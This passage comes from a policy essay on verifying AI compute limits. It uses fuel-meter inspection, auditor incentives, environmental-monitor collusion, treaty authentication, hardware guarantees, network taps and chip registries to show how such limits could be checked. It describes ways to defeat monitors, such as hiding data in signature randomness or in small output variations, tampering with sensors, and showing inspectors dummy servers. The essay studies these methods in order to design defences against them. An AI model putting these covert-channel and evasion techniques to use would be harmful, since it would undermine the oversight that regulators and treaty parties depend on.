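Michigan's fines look too weak to meet the deterrence condition. The Detroit News calculated that a typical station could make $3,000 a month by delivering 1% too little fuel. Inspections were 25 months apart on average, so a station could make $75,000 between them. In 2006 the state found 1,358 faulty meters and imposed $250,000 in fines, an average of $184 per meter. Most of those meters were presumably worn rather than rigged, but an owner who rigged a meter and could pass it off as worn risked little.

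The inspections were cheap. The programme's budget for the following year was $4.8 million, or about $90 per inspection at the 2006 rate, and that money also paid for checks on groceries and other goods. Convenience Store News' *Customers Eye Accuracy at the Gas Pump* quotes Tim Tyson, who chaired NCWM in about 2011, as saying that inspection in most states costs less than 70 cents per resident per year. At 70 cents, the national total would be roughly $220 million. According to NIST, the trade that the rules covered was already worth $4.5 trillion in 1998, so inspection cost less than 0.005% of it.

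### Is the money well spent?

In *Benefit of Legal Metrology for the Economy and Society*, a 2003 study for OIML's governing committee, Birch collected the available estimates. The most specific came from Canada, where officials combined the value of goods measured by each class of instrument with the errors inspectors found. They estimated that each dollar spent on regular inspections corrected $11.40 worth of measurement errors. When inspectors concentrated on the instruments with the most money at risk, the figure rose to $28.70.

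These figures, often called benefit-cost ratios, overstate the benefit. About 65% of the errors favoured the seller and 35% the buyer, and the Canadian figures add the two together. Correcting an error in either direction mostly moves money from one party to the other. Society as a whole gains from fewer disputes, more trust and fair competition, which the Canadian officials did not measure.

Birch also roughly calculates the effect of having no state control. Trade based on measurement is worth about half of GDP in a modern economy, so if the average error grew by 0.1%, the distortion would equal 0.05% of GDP, well above what governments spend on control. But the 0.1% is an assumption. Birch, who had run Australia's national measurement authority and favours state control, acknowledges that nobody had analysed what would happen if the state left measurement to the market.

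The two Canadian figures are more useful compared than alone because both use the same definition of benefit. By that definition, targeted inspections achieved two and a half times as much per dollar.

### What a compute inspectorate would cost

A compute regulator could easily target its inspections, because much of the computing is in a few places. Los Angeles County alone probably has more fuel stations than the world has data centres capable of a frontier training run.

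Suppose, with invented prices, that an accelerator rents for $2 an hour and a week-long visit by a team of inspectors costs $100,000. The training run in the earlier example, with 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, would use about $86 million of computing. Three visits during the run would cost $300,000, or 0.35% of the computing bill. Michigan spent at most about $1,000 a year per station, or 0.03% of a typical station's sales. Compute inspection would take a share more than ten times as large, but a licence fee could cover it without affecting anyone's decision to train a model.

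The regulator could also use Harrington's idea of basing inspections on an operator's record. An operator with a clean record might get a random visit every three months on average, while one caught tampering might have to pay for inspectors to live next to its data centre for several years.

Recruiting qualified inspectors would be harder than paying them. A weights and measures office can teach a recruit to use a five-gallon can. Checking accelerators for altered firmware or a skilfully repaired enclosure takes knowledge that chip makers and AI developers also want and can pay more for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies' safety practices, notes that many of the experts hold shares in those companies. It recommends that lead auditors own no direct equity in a company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs.

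A government that lacks experts may leave inspection to private auditors. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

### Who pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that changes. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor and submit the auditor's report each year. The rules were strict on paper. The state had to recertify auditors every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

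A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take and analyse the pollution samples. Some auditors were evidently inventing their readings. An independent team repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which would attract less attention than an excellent result.

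The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
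4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 50% more than the least accurate quarter.

Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants in the same year and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Better information presumably worked because the regulator was known to use it and could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

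Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A generous fee achieves little if the plant can add a bribe and nobody repeats the readings. Repeating the readings also has little effect if auditors need a reputation for leniency to be rehired.

All four changes would work for compute meters. A regulator could collect a fee from licence holders, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Suppose an auditor tests the meters on 300 chips and passes 30 that it knows to be false. If a second team retests 60 of the 300, chosen at random, before anyone can repair them, the chance that it picks none of the 30 false meters is about 1 in 1,000.

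### When monitoring is automatic

Signed readings sent straight from the chip would seem to make an honest auditor less important. China's experience with air pollution gives this some support. City governments, whose leaders are judged partly on air quality, handled the measurements until the central government automated them, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, a class of airborne particles, just before and just after each date. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air had not become dirtier overnight, so the earlier reports must have been about a quarter too low. The paper also found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

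Automation protected the data on its way to the capital but not the sensors, because local officials still ran the stations. Some sprayed water near the instruments to lower the readings. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the air samplers and sometimes took it out when the results became implausibly good. A signed compute meter would have the same weakness if it relied on a power sensor.

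In 2016 the central government therefore handed almost 1,500 stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, much as the researchers had done in Gujarat. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then started awarding other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The probability that a city had given its monitor such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

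After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Factories within 15 kilometres of a station also received fewer penalties for air pollution. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65% and 130% of the improvement the reform had brought.

The satellite evidence has another possible explanation. Yang (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a conference response with the same title as the study, points out that the satellite data average pollution over areas about ten kilometres across. If a city moved polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the station's readings would fall without being falsified, and the satellite might show no change. A city might also hire its monitor for innocent reasons, such as convenience. But collusion certainly happened in some places.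 In Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the monitoring firm, over tampering that had lowered readings by 30% to 50%. Yang still considers the reform an improvement, because cities now had to award contracts to get readings falsified, which had previously cost them nothing.

An operator can also cheat an automatic monitor by switching it off when readings would be high. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. The study tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. For compute, assuming peak-rate use during any gap in the record would remove this incentive.

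The Chinese case suggests adding a rule to the Gujarat package that auditors should do no other business with the operators they audit, during the audits or for some years afterwards. In AI, that business could include consulting work, free computing time or a future job. Such a rule might make auditors harder to recruit. Fisman and colleagues speculate that China did not ban side contracts because a ban might have put firms off bidding, and the pool of qualified AI auditors is also small.

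### The first AI audit requirements

Outside audits of AI developers are about to become common in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The law firm Morrison Foerster described an Illinois statute signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

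These audits appear to cover general safety practices rather than compute meters, but they will show how the market for AI auditors develops. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several safeguards for such an arrangement, including a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on auditors' other services, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it has audited. Publishing the terms of each audit may also help when the client pays. These measures are worth having, but the rules in Gujarat also looked adequate until someone repeated the measurements. The simplest addition would be for the government to commission repeat checks of a random share of the audits, which it could do without changing who pays for the original ones.

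### When a fine is not enough

Honest auditors and frequent visits make cheating more likely to be caught. A fine can then deter an operator that would cheat to save money, because the regulator can estimate the saving and set the fine higher. But a developer would probably exceed a compute cap mainly to get ahead of a rival. Arteaga and Flores found that competition makes Mexican fuel stations more honest, since drivers avoid a station they expect to cheat them. Competition among AI developers under a cap would probably have the opposite effect.

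Suppose a developer believes that a forbidden training run would put it six months ahead and that the lead is worth $10 billion. It can't repay a lead, so R is close to zero. Even if the developer had a 95% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10.5 billion to deter it. Volkswagen, a much older and richer company than most AI developers, paid the US government $4.3 billion. A developer can't pay more than it owns, and one that expects to fail unless it catches up may not care how large the fine is.

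Repayment could mean deleting the model. Deletion would remove most of the gain if it worked, but a copy fits on a few disks and the staff would remember what they had learned. Neither deletion nor a fine would undo the harm if thieves had already taken the model or it had done serious damage.

In such cases the regulator has to stop the run before it finishes. Its chance of doing so depends on how often inspectors visit and how long the regulator takes to confirm a suspicion and order a halt. If that takes 20 days, only visits in the first 70 days of a 90-day run are early enough.

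| Average time between random visits | Chance of stopping the run if the regulator acts at once | If it needs 20 days | If it needs 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 19% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 months | 63% | 54% | 28% |
| 30 days | 95% | 91% | 64% |

With visits every 30 days, cutting the response time from 60 days to 20 raises the chance from 64% to 91%. If the response time stayed at 60 days, inspectors would have to visit every 13 days on average to reach 91%.

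Officials can order a fuel pump out of use on the spot, but shutting down a data centre by mistake would be expensive. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 idle accelerators cost nearly $1 million a day, so an operator would want a quick appeal and perhaps compensation for a false alarm.

The regulator could sometimes investigate before stopping the run. Even at their peak rate, those 20,000 accelerators would need about 40 days to reach the cap of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 20 days if 8-bit arithmetic doubled their speed. If inspectors found false meters in the first week, they could let the run continue while they investigated, and order a pause only if they had not resolved the matter by the time the run neared the cap.

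## Metering between rival states

A weights and measures office can enter a fuel station, test the pumps against state-controlled standards, and punish the owner. Little of this power extends across borders. If a government runs a data centre, or protects the company that does, the other parties to a treaty have only the rights that this government grants them, and it can withdraw them.

| What domestic metering relies on | What becomes of it between rival states |
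|---|---|
| Officials can enter the premises, with a warrant if necessary | Foreign inspectors need the host state's consent, and the host can delay or expel them |
| The state holds the reference standards | Little changes, because a calculation takes the same number of operations in every country |
| One authority approves each design for everyone | Each side may suspect a hidden function in any chip that the other designed or made |
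| The owner has to accept the inspector's seals and equipment | The host may suspect that the equipment collects secrets |
| Courts decide whether an error was fraud | No court has power over both sides |
| The state can fine the owner and seize the meter | The other parties can impose sanctions or leave the treaty |

Punishment changes the most. A treaty has no fines, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this as a race between two blocs. In simplified form, suppose that staying in the treaty is worth 1 to each side. A side that cheats first wins the race with probability q, and victory is worth w. The race also carries a risk c of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. If defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating pays when

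(1 − c) × q × w > 1.

If a government has a 75% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it no longer gains by cheating once the risk of catastrophe reaches about 11%, close to the paper's own figure of 10%. If it values victory at 3, the risk would have to reach 56% to deter it. Early detection helps by shrinking the cheat's head start. If it cut the chance of winning to 60%, a government that valued victory at 1.5 would gain nothing by cheating, even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. A treaty meter can therefore be useful without making cheating impossible, provided that it exposes cheating quickly.

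### What a draft treaty asks for

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

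The site in the earlier example, with 20,000 accelerators at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. If inspectors visited at random, once every 30 days on average, there would be about a 5% chance of a visit within that time. Article VII of the draft therefore requires continuous on-site checks.

The checks would cover every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount. Within 120 days, each state would have to place all covered clusters in declared facilities. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction, so an operator couldn't remove chips from the count by declaring them faulty.

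Article VII lists six methods of checking how a site uses its chips:

1. inspectors on site;
2. tamper-proof cameras;
3. measurements of power, heat and network traffic;
4. devices on the chips, possibly including remote shutdown;
5. the operator's declarations of its work;
6. repeats of the declared calculations.

The technical body would choose among the methods. If it decided that none gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The article does not specify a maximum permissible error or a way to test the equipment.

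The technical body could also restrict the speed of the connections between chips, since a cable is easier to inspect than a counter. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than inference, so chips on slow cables could run existing models but would struggle to train large new ones. The restriction may not work for long, however. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

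Scher and colleagues expect to rely on inspectors at first, because the owners of today's chips could probably bypass any built-in monitoring. They cite the two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant as a precedent, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Foreign inspectors had much less freedom under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years they could watch former missile factories from outside and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, large vehicles leaving them, but they could not go in.

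Under Article VII, military and intelligence sites would have more automatic equipment and allow foreigners less access. This may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it puts the fewest inspectors where a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden run, so verification there would depend almost entirely on the equipment.

### Two demands on one device

Treaty equipment has to assure the inspector that its readings are genuine and the host that it reveals nothing else. These requirements are hard to meet together because an inspector would like to bring a sealed device that the host can't open, but the host would suspect that such a device was being used to spy.

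Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for a treaty banning nuclear tests. One state would place unattended seismic stations in the other's territory to detect underground explosions. The host would control the stations' surroundings and the communication line, so it could try to replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. In *The Practice of Authentication*, Simmons counts a message as authentic only if it comes from the supposed sender, nobody has altered it, and it does not repeat an earlier message.

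Encrypting the whole message would stop the host from forging it, but the host would be unable to tell whether the station was sending seismic data or military secrets. Simmons's solution was authentication without secrecy, in which the host can read the data and the inspector can use an attached code to verify that they are genuine.

If the station and the inspector authenticate readings with a shared secret key, anyone who holds the key can forge readings as well as check them. This is a problem in a treaty with many members, because every state that checks the readings would need the key. Digital signatures avoid this problem. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommends public-key methods for this kind of treaty.

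Signatures do not fully satisfy the host, because a device can hide a message inside the authentication code, as Simmons also discovered. Suppose a signing method allows 1,024 valid signatures for the same reading. The device can send ten secret bits by choosing one of them, since 2^10 is 1,024, and the host sees only a correct reading with a correct signature.

The same trick could leak far more from a compute meter. One common type of signature uses a new 32-byte random number each time. The meter could use stolen data in place of that number, and the inspecting state could recover the data if it had built the meter and kept a copy of its private key. With hourly reports from 20,000 accelerators, up to 1.4 gigabytes could leak during a 90-day run. That is a small part of a large model but more than enough for a developer's training code. A treaty meter should therefore use a signature method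 that allows only one valid signature for each reading.

The inspecting state should not have a copy of the private key, because with one it could forge evidence of a violation, and the host could dismiss real evidence as forged. One remedy is for each side to supply its own device to sign the same reading, and for both sides to accept the reading only if it has both signatures.

### What seismic stations had that compute meters lack

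The host has little reason to keep ground movements secret, so it can let the inspector see the raw data. But the raw data of an AI data centre include the model, the training methods and customers' messages, the things the host most wants to protect.

Analysts can also check seismic stations against one another. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how they look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with the rest of the network. The stations also have locked vaults with switches that report an intrusion, but the comparison would work even if those failed. A large explosion shakes the ground in other countries too, and a state can't falsify readings from stations it doesn't control. A training run, however, leaves no comparable signal in other countries.

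### What the IAEA's monitors can rely on

The IAEA uses unattended equipment much more widely. Scher and colleagues quote an undated count from the agency of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Sealing every accelerator in a single data centre with 20,000 of them would take almost as many seals.

A compute meter would need electronics similar to those used with a sensor protocol from Sandia National Laboratories (2019). The protocol requires each monitor to sign its data at the source and number every message. An enclosure destroys the private signing key if it detects tampering.

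Remote monitors for nuclear inspectors also encrypt their data. Coram, Hymel and colleagues warn in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* that an adversary who could merely read the messages might weaken the inspectors' ability to check an operator's declarations. They also note that the keys are difficult to manage. Encryption prevents the host from reading what leaves its own site, which is the problem Simmons tried to avoid. Host states may accept this from an international agency they have agreed to admit, but would be less likely to accept it from a rival.

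*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a compromise for arms control, a device called the Red Box. It combines secret and public keys so that the host can review the data and black out parts before handing the data over, while the other side can still confirm that the rest is genuine. A compute meter could do something similar by signing a separate hash of each item in a report. The operator could then withhold a project's name and still prove the number of operations.

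Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they monitor a physical material. Detectors can find it at a border because it is radioactive, as Ansari notes, but they would not find a smuggled chip. Uranium also has to be somewhere. If a store should contain 100 kilograms and contains 90, an inspector who arrives later can still measure the shortage, whereas last month's computing leaves nothing to weigh.

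Many IAEA seals also protect things that should stay as they are, such as stored material. Seals would work well on accelerators that a treaty requires to be switched off. For accelerators in use, the monitoring equipment has to establish the purpose of billions of changing operations.

### A device on the chip that several states control

One group of researchers wants to put the trusted third party inside the hardware. Their designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), are built around the guarantee processor and enclosure described earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that rival states will rarely find an inspector they all trust, but could trust a device if its design is public and they can watch it being made. The states would take random samples apart to check that the chips match the design. The device could sign a statement that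 a run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact count.

The device could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a run above a certain size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that a few major states or blocs each hold a signing key, and that the chips accept new rules only if all of them sign. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock itself, so operators would have to install the latest rules to keep their chips running.

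Expiry creates a new danger, because a state could refuse to sign anything and let every chip in the world lock. The proposal therefore allows some of the states to extend the existing rules. The number of signatures needed for an extension is a difficult choice. With three states, the options are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign | Who could secretly keep the old rules alive |
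|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one state |
| Two | Any two together | Any two together |
| Three | Any one state | Only all three together |

Secret extensions matter when the states have just agreed on stricter rules, because a state could sign the new rules in public, extend the old ones in private, and run a hidden data centre under them. One possible defence, not yet worked out in detail, is to keep each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that a state can't approve two conflicting versions unnoticed.

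Voting on new rules would avoid giving each state a veto. If a rule needed 67 of 100 votes to pass, a state would need 34 votes to block it. But the other states could vote to slow down chips that a state with fewer votes depended on, so major powers would probably insist on a veto.

Enforcement also carries a risk that record-keeping does not. If one state secretly learned to disable the controls on its own chips and then refused to sign the update that fixed the flaw, its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If the devices only produced evidence, the rivals could stop complying as soon as they discovered the cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that a treaty based on evidence alone would probably be more stable. States that make chips could gradually leave either kind of treaty by producing ordinary ones.

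The strongest argument against flexHEGs is that both sides must trust the same chip. A public design does not prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a sabotage method that changes only the chemical treatment of parts of the chip. The method adds no circuits and is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Taking more sample chips apart would not help if examiners can't see the change.

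The history of arms control is also discouraging. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A guarantee processor would be far more complex.

Like any meter built into the chip, flexHEGs would take years to develop and deploy. Ansari classifies joint control of keys by several states as speculative.

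### Recording a data centre's traffic

Cankaya advises researchers to stop looking for a complex chip that two rivals would both trust. In the alternative design, each side uses its own computers and checks the other's, and both need to trust only simple optical parts such as glass fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. It would work as follows:

1. A network tap that the inspecting state relies on copies all data entering or leaving a group of accelerators and calculates hashes of them.
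2. Only the hashes go to the inspector. A splitter sends the operator the same light signal, so the operator can confirm that it contains nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data, with a list of what each part was for.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated computer room on its own site.
5. At least three sets of computers in that room, from the operator's side, the inspector's side and a third party, repeat the work and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

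As with sampling chips, about 300 reliable checks that find no violations would give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the recorded work broke the rules.

Checking computing work by repeating it is closer to auditing a ledger than to reading a meter. Cankaya argues that a total FLOP count, or the shares of training and inference, would not be enough to catch a state that was cheating secretly. A count is still the most direct evidence of whether a state has kept to a simple FLOP cap, but repeating the work can also expose training that an operator has labelled as inference.

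*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an April 2026 Oxford paper that Cankaya also worked on, designs the tap in more detail. It mainly addresses the problem Simmons found, that apparently innocent data can carry hidden messages. An operator could smuggle out the results of a secret run by varying the timing or order of data packets, or the unused fields in their headers. The proposed gateway evens out the timing and overwrites those fields.

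Some of the fields need random numbers, and a side that chose these alone could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore choose them jointly. Each side picks a number and commits to it, for instance by sending a hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.

The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and the operator can use them to hide about 0.1 bits in each token of output. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. With the 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example, it would take about 23 days. Making the calculations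 exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and recent work suggests that operators could do so without slowing their systems much.

Training is harder to record than inference. The chips in a training run constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the tap must either surround the whole cluster or record the traffic on its fastest internal cables. Nobody has yet shown that simple optical taps can record those cables' traffic at the necessary speed and scale. A tap around the cluster would detect a secretly trained model when it left the cluster, but not while the operator used it inside.

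Cankaya wants a system that operators could add to existing data centres within months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Most of the parts are already on sale, and the Oxford paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. As of April 2026, however, the gateway was still only a design. If rivals signed a treaty in the next few years, recording traffic would still be the more realistic option, because they would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

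The main objection is that the design works only if all data entering or leaving passes through the tap. Someone would have to watch everyone who enters, inspect the cabling, and listen for radio signals or messages sent through the power lines. Both sides would then be trusting guards and walls instead of a chip, and a military data centre would be reluctant to admit the guards.

False alarms would cause trouble under either design. Two results may disagree because of fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray, and rival states have no court to decide which it was. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree beforehand on how far each successive stage of an investigation may go. They would also need a limit on faults, because a deliberate failure could send a one-bit message.

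### How host states have reacted

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued publicly that they should not contain kill switches either. Proposing a monitoring feature had been enough to make the buyer's government suspicious of existing chips.

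China was suspicious of features that one government might impose on another. A treaty would let both sides negotiate the features and apply them to their own chips, which should be easier to accept. But Ansari reports resistance from countries that fear American dominance of AI. Remote shutdown raises the strongest objections, since not even the IAEA can switch off a country's reactors from a distance. A treaty limited to collecting evidence would avoid this objection.

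The United States would presumably be just as suspicious of a Chinese device in an American data centre. That is a practical argument for designs in which each side brings its own equipment and can watch everything the other's equipment sends.

### Could rivals accept each other's tests?

Since 2018, the OIML's certification system for legal metrology has let a manufacturer have a design tested in one participating country and use the report to apply for type approval in others, so countries can avoid repeating each other's tests. The testing laboratory normally has to prove its competence through accreditation or peer assessment. Other countries accept the reports voluntarily and can ask for additional tests.

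Accepting each other's test reports would suit allies with similar licensing laws. A British regulator could accept a German laboratory's report on a new compute meter, so the manufacturer would not have to pay for the same tests twice. With shop scales, a wrong report does limited harm, and the importing country can test the scales itself once they arrive.

Rival states could not rely on this system in the same way. Peer assessment can show that a laboratory can test a chip properly, but not that it would report a flaw its own government wanted to exploit. The system also covers only the meter's design, while a treaty depends on thousands of individual meters inside the other state's data centres.

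Rivals could still adopt the common test methods. They could agree on a set of calculations, a permissible error and a way of choosing sample chips at random. Each side's laboratory would test half of the samples, then swap them and test the other half. If the Chinese laboratory found an error of 1% and the American one found 6% on the same chip, they could repeat the calculation together, and neither would have to rely on the other's claim about how many operations the calculation contained.

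## Compute that no meter sees

An electricity customer can steal power without tampering with the meter by running a cable around it, and the meter will still pass every test. Utilities can catch the theft by comparing the electricity they supply with the electricity they bill for, after allowing for energy lost in the wires. In the United States, those losses averaged about 5% of the electricity sent out between 2018 and 2022, according to the Energy Information Administration.

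A national total is too coarse to expose a thief. Suppose 50 houses on a street each pay for 1 kW, and one of them takes another 5 kW without paying. A meter at the street's transformer would show that supply exceeds the bills by 10%, before losses. In a national total for a million such houses, the same theft would be 0.0005%.

An operator could avoid a compute meter in a similar way, by running accelerators that have no meter or by never declaring the building that houses them. A regulator could look for this by comparing the number of accelerators made with the number registered, and the electricity a site uses with the computing work its operator reports.

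### Chips made and chips registered

A chip registry would list every accelerator with its serial number, owner and location. At any date, the balance would be

missing chips = chips made − chips registered in use − chips in transit or storage − chips certified as destroyed.

Chip production should be the easiest of these to measure, because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that accelerators need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They do not expect anyone to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex.

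For chips already sold, outsiders have only estimates. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works out the numbers mainly from company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to show how much is missing:

| Frontier AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
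| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch has identified | About 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Its figure is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85% of chips are not necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

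Even a million accelerators, at 40% utilisation as in the earlier example, could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or 44 times the cap of 7 × 10^25. This gap is only 5% of the estimated total, so a 5% error in that total could double the gap or close it. A treaty would therefore need production records from the factories themselves.

Known smuggling is smaller than this margin of error. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 2% of Epoch's total. As with the houses, the comparison works better on small groups. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. If a distributor bought 10,000 chips and its customers registered 9,200, the missing 800 would be 8% of its purchases, and an investigator could ask the distributor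 where they went.

Investigators already follow some of these chains. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped routes to China through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports. It also examined who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. They rate its effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, also records cumulative shipments but not what is in most data centres now.

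A visit is better evidence, though smugglers can stage that too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors dummies with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the stickers. Having each chip sign a random number with its private key would be a stronger test, since a dummy has no key.

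### Electricity used and work reported

The second comparison is a check for undeclared chips at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the site in the earlier example, with 20,000 accelerators, would use about 43 million kWh in 90 days. The site's reported compute is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh.

If the operator ran another 5,000 accelerators without declaring them, the site would use about 54 million kWh, and the reported work per kWh would fall by a fifth. A regulator could notice this by comparing the site with others that use the same chips. An extra 500 accelerators would raise electricity use by only 2.5%, and a hot summer might explain that increase even if the power readings were accurate.

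An operator can also generate electricity on site, as some data centres do, and then the utility's records understate its consumption. A regulator would have to meter the generators as well. These measures don't help with a building that the regulator doesn't know about.

### Why small sites are the hardest to find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. The eight sets of proposals they reviewed concentrate on the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first if the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

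As the limit falls, monitoring known chips becomes more expensive because there are more sites to cover. It remains possible, since new chips still come from the same few factories and officials can cut the power in the worst case. Hidden sites become harder to find, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are far more buildings of that size to search.

Analysts find data centres in satellite images largely by their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a site with 10,000 H100s has to remove about 10 MW of heat. This takes cooling towers or large water chillers, yet the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so this much cooling equipment on a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a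 hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits into a shipping container.

The danger from such sites depends on the cap. The table assumes 40% utilisation and compares the cap in the earlier example with the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Hidden accelerators | Power | Cooling visible from above | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 3 days | 7 months |
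| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 5.5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9.5 months | 55 years |

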